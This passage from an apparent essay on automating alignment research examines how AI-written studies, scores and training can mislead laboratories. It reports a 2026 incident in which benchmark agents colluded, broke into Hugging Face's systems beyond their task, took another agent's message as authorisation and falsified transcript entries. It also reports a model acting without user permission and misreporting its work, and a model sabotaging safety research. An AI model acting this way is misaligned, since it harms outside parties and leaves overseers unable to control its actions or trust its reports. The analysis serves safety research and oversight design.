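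P(unsafe) = 0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.051

This is about 5%, or roughly 50 times the first estimate, although none of the ten studies contains a mistake. Nor does it help much to run more studies of the same kind:

| Number of studies | Chance of "unsafe" if independent | Chance of "unsafe" if all share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

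After ten studies, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the premise, so ten more studies would barely reduce that risk. But research that cut the doubt about the premise from 10% to 5% would lower the total risk to about 2.6%.

The assumption that the results don't change the 10% is a simplification. Suppose each study gives a favourable result two times in three for a safe model and one time in three for an unsafe one. Even a safe model should then get about three unfavourable results out of ten. Ten favourable results in a row might mean that the studies would have come out that way whether or not the model was safe, which should make the laboratory more suspicious of the premise.

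Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways studies can depend on each other. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods. Some links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others are hidden, and a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Many papers can also become unreliable at once, if they all rely on the assumption that agents can't do something and a new agent learns to do it.

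A laboratory could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick a few decisive papers, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice. It could also borrow from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These networks make the known links explicit but omit any that nobody has thought of.

Even with narrow tasks, a laboratory still has to work out how much evidence a set of good scores provides that a model is safe. Anthropic's August study produced separate scores for ten alignment failures, but the researchers audited the winning methods with the same tool and the same kind of AI judge. If the judge misreads some type of reply, several of the audits could be wrong for the same reason.

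### Whether readers would simply discount AI research

One objection is that readers won't be fooled so easily. People who know that agents produce plausible mistakes will give the agents' papers less weight, perhaps treating millions of them like a few thousand human-written ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, because the laboratory would pay for a great deal of research and learn little from it.

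This is probably right about a lot of ordinary research, and it is a fair objection to the idea that laboratories believe whatever their agents write. But discounting each paper separately doesn't correct for a premise that all of the papers share. Suppose readers treat each of the ten 2:1 results as only 1.5:1 evidence. They will put the chance of "unsafe" at 1.7%, when it should be 5.1%. Treating each result as about 1.34:1 would give the right answer, but if the agents then wrote ten more papers on the same premise, the readers' estimate would fall to 0.3% while the correct one stayed at about 5%. Readers would have to discount the papers as a group, which requires knowing what they have in common.

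Readers who give little weight to new evidence mostly keep their earlier opinion, so a cautious laboratory will stay cautious. One that was already confident in its model will also stay confident, especially if it discounts its agents' warnings as heavily as their good news.

The objection is a reason to expect less false confidence, but lost productivity would be a serious failure too, because research that nobody dares to use can't help safety work keep pace with capabilities work. The objection is also an argument for narrow tasks, since staff who have run a held-out test themselves don't need to discount the result much just because an agent invented the method.

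### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Discounting everything agents write is crude, because it treats careful and careless work alike. Readers could do better if they knew how a particular agent works. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. With a textbook on string theory, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or look at the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it.

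Most judgements combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee wouldn't hide bugs.

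Reviewers of human research routinely rely on this kind of background knowledge. They can usually assume that the author was trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI agent, so people may need to examine its output more thoroughly than a colleague's.

Researchers are trying to strengthen both kinds of evaluation. For outputs, they are developing scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. For instance, AI systems can break a hard question into easier parts, or argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new string theory this way, even with the help of AI debaters. But he notes that automated researchers only have to match top human experts, so judging their work is easier than judging superhuman work.

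Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the easier parts will still need judgement. A reviewer might have to decide how far an experiment on a deliberately flawed model applies to a new agent, and experts may disagree about that too. People must then combine the answers, which brings back the problem of shared premises.

On the process side, researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. Carlsmith's example is a model trained on physics problems of difficulty 1. If it also does well at difficulty 2, which people can still check, that is some evidence that it will do well at difficulty 3, which they can't check. Researchers may also look at a model's internals to find out what it is trying to do. However, a scheming model could behave well on the easy problems to mislead researchers.

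Bowkis and colleagues see a problem with the first of these methods even without scheming. To confirm that good performance has carried over to a task people cannot grade, they would need to grade that task. Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to predict the results of its existing honesty tests. The agent may become very good at predicting them, but this will help it design better tests only to the extent that the existing ones measure honesty.

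A narrow task is meant to let staff rely on testing an agent's output, without needing to know much about the agent's reasoning or motives. But they learn little from the final score about what else the agent did to get it.

### What a fixed question does not limit

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into assigned software and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The mandate was about as narrow as possible, with a fixed goal and an automatic scorer. Within days, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no agent's task included this.

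METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

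Much of the trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident.

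Agents given impossible tasks could have reported that the tasks were impossible, but they rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. Of the four parts of a mandate, the question and the measure were fixed, the method was open in practice, and the agents had no good way to stop. OpenAI counts the lack of a safe way to stop among the main causes.

The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises attempts to find answers online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had found a way to work out the flags within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents spent days on an attack that, as OpenAI notes, did not improve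 their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task but carried on. One stopped over doubts about using an outside company's systems, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had authorised it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. All the agents had received the same kind of narrow task, so the task alone doesn't explain which of them stayed within it.

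These agents weren't doing alignment research, and we can't tell from the incident how often research agents would behave this way. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do, and most of the activity came from an internal model that it never planned to release. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, with no change to the question, when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

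Monitoring would probably have helped as well. OpenAI says that its system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running on these evaluations. One internal team had already noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A laboratory that monitors how its agents work still needs someone to recognise what an alert means and stop the run.

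The investigators faced the problem of volume that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to analyse, and METR says they had to delegate much of the work to "often-unreliable AI agents". Agents had also successfully falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though all the cases the investigators saw were small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

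OpenAI now plans to make more use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This opens the mandate slightly, since the agent may now answer that the task is faulty. The change should remove one of the main causes of the July incident. But the July agents put much of their effort into making their work look legitimate to a check they only imagined. Some agents that know a grader will assess their process may try to make it look good, so the grader itself needs independent checks.

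### Persistence and scope

OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it did intend to release. The launch was due in October 2026, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported in late September that the company had dropped it after internal tests. The model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

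GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some respects, and showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to keep working when it runs into difficulties. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but worse at staying in scope.

A laboratory cannot assume that each new model will respect security boundaries and stay within its authorised scope better than the last. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The version after Astra lost some of that progress while becoming more capable of completing long tasks alone.

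The trade-off is awkward for automated research because agents have to keep going after most of their ideas fail. An agent that gives up after two failed experiments won't find a better training method, but a very persistent one may start to treat access controls as obstacles to get around. A laboratory can test for this by giving agents some tasks it knows are impossible and recording what they do. It can also limit what the agents can access, so that they do less damage if they go out of scope.

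## How checking favours work inside the given question

Agents that never cheat and respect every access control can still produce a lopsided body of research because of how laboratories check it. Staff can check an answer against the measure that came with the question, but they can't check a proposal to change the question that way, because the proposal disputes the measure.

In the sycophancy test described earlier, every user is wrong. Agent A trains a model that contradicts everybody, and it scores 95%. Agent B notices the flaw in the test and adds users who are right to its training data. Its model evaluates each claim on its merits but agrees with wrong users slightly more often, so it scores 88%. Agent A ranks higher on the leaderboard even though Agent B's work is more useful.

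The selection argument generalises from cases like this. If work inside the given question passes checks more easily than work that reframes it, a laboratory that relies on checks will gradually come to do mostly the first kind, even if nobody there dislikes reframing.

### Where the selection happens

Selection starts before the agents begin work, when people choose which problems to give them. People can easily check whether a problem has a suitable benchmark, as Anthropic did for its August experiment. But a benchmark doesn't show how much a problem matters, or whether a problem without one matters more.

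Once an agent is at work, the score affects which ideas it tries. After each attempt the agent learns whether the score went up, and it can build on whatever raised it. A day spent examining the test earns nothing on the leaderboard. The agent may stumble on a flaw while trying to raise the score, but following it up takes time away from raising the score. (Anthropic's agents also tended to converge on similar ideas, although they could use almost any method.)

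Staff reviewing an agent's work can confirm a result on the given question by rerunning the test. To assess a proposal to change the question, they have to weigh an argument, and if they approve it, they may no longer be able to compare new results with any of the earlier ones. Researchers have studied how grant reviewers make similar choices. Staff also judge only what reaches them, so if no agent questions a flawed test, they may never hear of the flaw.

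Unlike a leaderboard, which affects one project, training can carry the effect into every later project that uses the model. If a developer rewards a model whenever an automatic test confirms its result, the model becomes more likely to do whatever led to those results. The test checks whether an answer is right, but not which other approaches the model could have taken or whether the question was worth answering.

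Managers then have to decide how to allocate the next month's computing budget. They can compare existing projects by how much each has improved its score per hour of computing, but they have no such figure for a question that nobody has worked on. The budget therefore tends to go to projects that have already improved their scores. The extra computing improves those scores further, which makes the same projects look like even better uses of the budget.

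### An illustrative model

How much this matters depends on how often the selection repeats. Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of research proposals are reframings. They pass the laboratory's checks with probability p = 0.1, while in-frame proposals pass with probability q = 0.4. Agents then model their next proposals on the ones that passed, in the same proportions. Each round multiplies the odds of a reframing by p/q:

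odds after n rounds = starting odds × (p/q)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are reframings, and ten of those pass, along with 360 of the 900 in-frame proposals. The share of reframings falls from 10% to 2.7% (10 of 370), and after two more rounds at the same pass rates it is 0.2%. The decline depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates, so it would be just as fast in a laboratory that passed twice as many proposals of both kinds.

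| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| A fifth of rejected reframings earn credit later | 10% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 5% of places reserved for reframings | 10% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

Late credit slows the decline. Suppose the laboratory reviews rejected reframings before it plans the next round and finds that a fifth of them deserve credit. The effective pass rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.28. To keep the share at 10%, a third of the rejected reframings would have to earn credit. If credit takes five rounds to arrive, agents will have nearly stopped proposing reframings by then.

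If 5% of the places in every round are reserved for reframings, regardless of how earlier ones did, their total share settles at about 6.7%. The reservation guarantees the number of reframings but not their quality. Agents could also relabel ordinary work as reframing to get a reserved place, so somebody has to judge what counts.

A falling share of reframings isn't always a loss, because most proposals to change a question may deserve to fail. If the laboratory rejected 90 bad reframings and passed ten good ones, its checks worked perfectly in that round. But the next 1,000 proposals would include only 27 reframings. If a tenth of those are good, the laboratory has about three good reframings to find instead of ten.

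The decline is probably smaller in practice than in the model, because real laboratories also get ideas from outside papers, new staff and surprising failures. A laboratory could estimate its own p and q by labelling the proposals it receives and recording which ones pass.

### When one worker has two tasks

In the odds model, checks choose between proposals. Economists have studied a different effect, in which one worker moves effort towards whatever the employer measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. (In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina took a shortcut and gave her geography classes answers to the state tests.)

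In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort has a personal cost. The employer benefits from all the tasks but may have only a noisy measure of some and no measure of others. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to what it measures. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus rate is:

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

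B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much harder or easier work on one task makes extra work on the other, and it is positive if the tasks compete for the worker's attention. The denominator lowers the bonus if the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

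Suppose the measure is exact, so the denominator is 1, and effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus rate is 1. If they compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the rate drops to 0.5. If effort on the unmeasured task is worth 3 instead of 1, the rate becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer would do best to penalise the output it can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care goes into the work. The result needs these assumptions:

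- The contractor can move effort freely from one task to the other.
- The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it.
- The job is worthless without any care.

The best contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would draw all the effort away from care.

For a research agent, raising the score is the measured task and questioning the test is the unmeasured one. The comparison is imperfect because an agent earns no wage. Its closest equivalent to a bonus is the reward it receives in training, together with any instruction to get the highest score it can. Its effort is limited during a 48-hour run on one processor, but a laboratory can run more copies if it has the computing power. Work on one task may also make the other easier. An agent that reads hundreds of transcripts to raise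 the score may notice what is wrong with the test. If so, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding the score encourages both tasks. An agent that follows instructions might also spend a tenth of its time criticising the test simply because someone asked it to.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that an employer give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, even if the workers are equally able. A laboratory could similarly have some agents try to raise the score and others, who gain nothing from a higher score, look for faults in the test. But the agents looking for faults would miss whatever they might have learned from trying to raise the score themselves.

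### Whether training on checkable answers narrows a model

Developers often train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets models solve new problems or mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

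The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of how much the model can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%, because before training it would almost certainly have solved B at least once in 256 attempts.

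Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than the original models when both had few attempts, but worse when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 questions that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

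A model can also keep solving the same problems but in fewer ways. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built tasks that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task with three versions of RLVR, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 colouring problems, with eight attempts at each. Every answer was correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. They could test only the finished model, so they can't say whether RLVR caused this.

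The proposed explanation for the narrowing is a feedback loop. Training most often reinforces the solution the model tries most, which makes the model try it even more. Rare solutions eventually stop appearing, and training can then no longer reinforce them. The reward doesn't favour any correct solution over another. In the odds model, equal pass rates would keep the shares constant, but with this feedback a small early lead can be enough to eliminate the alternatives.

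Developers can counteract this loop. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety improved. This is much like a reserved share, but it protects only solutions the model has already found.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which models lose the alternatives. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Between an early and a late stage of training, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Over the same period, the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. (The untrained model had found only 9.7%, mostly because it rarely wrote answers in a valid format, so the earliest training did widen the range.)

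Most of the loss came at the first step. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that the trained model seldom chose, such as "4 ×", it completed a solution 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. The model could still complete these solutions but had mostly stopped starting them. This result is suggestive for research agents because choosing an opening is more like choosing a frame than doing the arithmetic is, although every solution to a Countdown puzzle answers the same fixed question.

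Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interpret the fall in pass@k differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Ordinary RLVR made some of these solvable, but the gain was hidden because the model became unable to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

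They blame much of this on how developers allocate training effort. Over 20 passes through the training problems, the weight of problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. From the fifth pass to the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly locates the damage in problems the original model rarely solved, because training can settle on a wrong approach before finding a right one.

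Outside help can further expand the range of problems a model can solve. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it under common versions of RLVR, because no attempt did better than any other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR.

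*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can reach new solutions just by getting better at what they already do. If a solution needs 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate over whether training creates new abilities unresolved. It suggests that training mostly sharpens existing abilities but may bring out new behaviour near the edge of a model's competence.

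Ordinary RLVR seems to narrow the range of solutions, but the extent depends on the training recipe. Most of the models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the problems all had answers that a program could check. The experiments also kept the question fixed, so they don't show whether a model trained this way becomes less likely to object to a bad question. A laboratory could test this by giving a model research tasks with flawed measures, before and after RLVR, and counting how often it points out the flaws.

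### Reframings that people can check

Some reframings are easy to check once proposed, contrary to the selection argument's premise that reframings do badly under checking. An agent that thinks the sycophancy score mixes two behaviours can predict that telling the model its user is a beginner will reduce one and leave the other unchanged. Staff could test this in an afternoon. For reframings like this, p might be as high as q.

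However, a high pass rate helps only the reframings that agents submit. Suppose reviewers pass reframings and in-frame work equally often, but agents write up their ideas for reframings only a quarter as often as their in-frame ideas, because reframings earn them no points. The odds would fall by a factor of four per round, as before.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange with Carlsmith that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Wentworth thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between two nerve cells, mostly by diffusion, and that the sources wrongly attributed this to reabsorption. A researcher who only repeated the experiments would get both numbers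 again and might conclude that biology is messy. To resolve the conflict, someone has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what its authors think.

Wentworth concludes that training on experimental results won't make an AI system good at ordinary science unless it also happens to teach this kind of thinking. But he expects market pressure to help, because companies that want to automate science will need systems that can think this way. Carlsmith agrees about the market pressure, but he wouldn't count this example as conceptual research in his sense, because biologists could plausibly test an agent's suggestion that the one-millisecond figure measured diffusion.

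They disagree about how much this solves. Wentworth can usually verify a system's claim that his analysis is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. He says that language models already fail to mention basic confusions in ideas he shows them. A developer could therefore reward a system for every verified insight without knowing how many insights it fails to produce. This is a serious problem for any plan to fix the selection effect by rewarding good objections, because nobody can deduct points for an objection that neither the agent nor the staff found.

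Staff could partly measure such omissions by hiding a known conceptual error in each of, say, 100 research papers and counting how many the agent finds, although the result would cover only the kinds of error that people already understand. Another participant in the discussion proposed a lower standard, that the system shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. A laboratory could test that by having experts review the same papers.

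Carlsmith doubts that the problem is special to alignment, at least if the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas. To him, getting a system to raise good objections seems similar to getting it to propose a more efficient model architecture, which people can then test. He wants to know why alignment would be harder to automate than capabilities research, which general pessimism about reinforcement learning doesn't explain. Wentworth roughly agrees, but says this leaves open which methods would make AI systems good at either kind of research.

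The argument that market pressure will produce agents able to question a test is convincing, because a drug company, for example, has good reason to want agents that notice when a measurement doesn't mean what it seems to. But even if agents have this general skill, an alignment laboratory would still have to give them a reason to use it.

A more optimistic reply is that sufficiently capable systems will find whatever checkable reframings exist. Wentworth accepts this for very capable systems, if all the progress that matters is verifiable. He is much more doubtful about roughly human-level AI researchers trained with a realistic amount of reinforcement learning, which are the systems laboratories hope to use first.

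Greater capability also doesn't change what the agent is looking for. An agent told to raise a score will look for reframings that raise it, and there may be many. If it realises that sycophancy has two causes, it can treat each one separately and will probably score higher, so checking favours that discovery. Agent B's discovery was about the test itself, and acting on it lowered the score. Given the same test and instructions, a more capable agent would probably get closer to 100% by producing a model that contradicts everybody.

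## What is lost when the question cannot change

Little would be lost by keeping agents to the given question if laboratories rarely asked bad questions or could easily fix them. The cases below, in which people replaced the original question, show what such a change can contribute. They don't show how often it helps, because people mostly forget the attempts that led nowhere.

### From the goal people set to the goal a system learns

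Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, by specifying an objective, such as a reward for reaching a door. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model until it scores well. A natural question is therefore which objective to specify. If that is the question, misbehaviour must mean that the objective failed to capture what people wanted and that somebody has to write a better one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that this leaves out a second problem. A model may score well in training because it pursues a goal that differs from the intended one but happens to earn the same reward. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors,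 the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

The reward in this example was correct, since it paid for reaching doors and the developers wanted the agent to reach doors. Rewriting it would not have helped. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separated outer alignment, which is matching the objective to what people want, from inner alignment, which is matching the goal a system learns to the objective. (They had in mind systems that search among options for those that best meet some internal goal, which not every trained model does.)

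A researcher told to raise the agent's success rate would probably not have found the problem. An agent with either goal scores 100% on 1,000 mazes with red doors, and also on another 1,000 mazes held back from the same set. Only a test with blue doors distinguishes the two goals, and nobody has much reason to build one unless they already suspect the fault.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, without experiments, that a trained system may pursue a goal different from the one it was trained for. They compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They warned that the analogy breaks down under close scrutiny. The idea had forerunners, including work by Leike and others on the gap between the reward and the goal a system appears to pursue. A laboratory that accepted only improved scores would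 have had no grounds for accepting the 2019 argument when it appeared.

### Turning an untestable question into a score

"How can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?" is a good question, but nobody could test an answer to it because such systems didn't exist. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier work either studied the problem through theory and toy problems or ran experiments on people supervising existing models, which left out what makes the problem hard.

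The weak-to-strong experiment got around the obstacle by using a small model as the supervisor in place of a person. A researcher restricted to improving human ratings of existing chatbots could have kept raising that score without ever needing this idea, because people could still judge those chatbots competently. People had to change the question first, by changing who supervised whom and therefore what was measured. The new measure was the performance gap recovered, on which Anthropic's agents did so well in April 2026.

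The new question could also be a bad one, and Burns and colleagues treat it as provisional. They suggest checking whether the results look similar when, for instance, eight-year-old children supervise the strongest models. They also began to test one of their worries, that large models are easy to teach because they have already read so much competent human writing. When they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, teach a model that had learned from images without labels, the student still did much better than its teacher.

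An agent told to raise the performance gap recovered has no reason to run either check, since neither would raise the score.

### A surprise in an experiment about something else

Truthful AI, a non-profit led by Owain Evans, wanted to know whether language models can describe behaviour they have picked up in training. Its researchers trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they asked a trained model about itself, it rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It also rated its own alignment at only 40.

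Jan Betley, one of the researchers, wondered whether the second rating was true as well. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. He then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or whom to invite to dinner. Some answers recommended taking dangerous doses of sleeping pills or inviting Nazis. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, and the question became why training on one narrow fault makes a model worse in unrelated ways.

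Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the group discovered this result "in a way by accident" and had no theory that led them to look for it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he knew of no earlier argument that predicted it. The group had also described the experiment to some researchers and asked them to guess the outcome, and those researchers didn't expect the result.

Evans at first thought the training might have broken the model, so that it answered at random. To check, the group trained comparison models. Training on secure code produced almost no misalignment, at most one or two per cent. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a computer security class, produced far less than the original data did. So neither writing code nor insecure code by itself was the cause. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant slipping flaws past an unsuspecting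 user.

A researcher held to the first question might not have got this far. The original study included the self-rating of 40, but none of the work that followed. A score for self-knowledge would compare what the model says about itself with what researchers know about it. Since they knew only about the bad code, a rating of 40 would have looked like a mistake, with the model exaggerating a small fault into a general one. An agent working to improve that score might have trained the model to stop giving that rating.

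Even an agent that looked further could have missed the effect. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, but only 5.9% on a larger set. At the lower rate, ten independent answers would all look normal about 54% of the time.

The new question led to plenty of ordinary, checkable research. Quanta Magazine reports that a group at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical and financial advice instead of code and got malicious answers 40% of the time. OpenAI found that such training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model has already learned, and that further training can reverse the effect. Evans also described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks under fairly realistic training conditions. The model became misaligned more broadly, and when the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety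 research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. A laboratory that plans to use such models as alignment researchers would badly want to know this, and could not have learned it from a score for self-knowledge.

### Cockpits and credit models

The clearest case outside AI comes from aviation. Manufacturers automated more and more of the cockpit to reduce pilots' workload, add capabilities and save fuel. They asked whether the equipment worked as specified and whether it lightened the crew's work. On the whole it did both, and the highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the previous generation.

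On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after its crew and its autopilot had worked against each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team to study how pilots interact with automation, and published the team's findings in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Traditional safety assessments often failed to pinpoint weaknesses that could lead to an accident, so the team looked at incidents, errors and difficulties in training. Pilots often reported that the automation had surprised them, and asked what it was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. The certification rules didn't cover much of this, because the main human factor they considered was workload.

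*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how designers reacted to such incidents. Some said that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. That answer is hard to dispute if every accident must be the fault of either the machine or the person. Woods and Sarter, who had taken part in the FAA's study, asked instead how the two coordinate. They found that surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate instruction, the pilots had an incomplete picture of how it worked, and the displays gave them little warning of what it would do next. These conditions can all occur together even when the equipment meets its specification.

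An engineer who only checked cockpits against their specifications would have kept finding that they passed. Yet researchers had been collecting evidence of a problem, in the form of pilots' puzzled questions, since at least 1989, five years before Nagoya. The FAA team benefited from having some freedom to change its question. It was assigned to examine the interface, but quickly decided that this was too narrow and also examined what the underlying systems did. The better question didn't bring a quick solution, and the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) still sent the FAA 29 findings and 18 recommendations about modern cockpit systems.

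Credit models before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar fault, although people disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on the models and how much on their users. Banks pooled mortgages and sold securities that lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together. Analysts used past defaults to estimate how likely this was, but much of their data came from years when US house prices were rising. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at once. The analysts needed to ask what a national fall in prices would do, but their data contained little about that.

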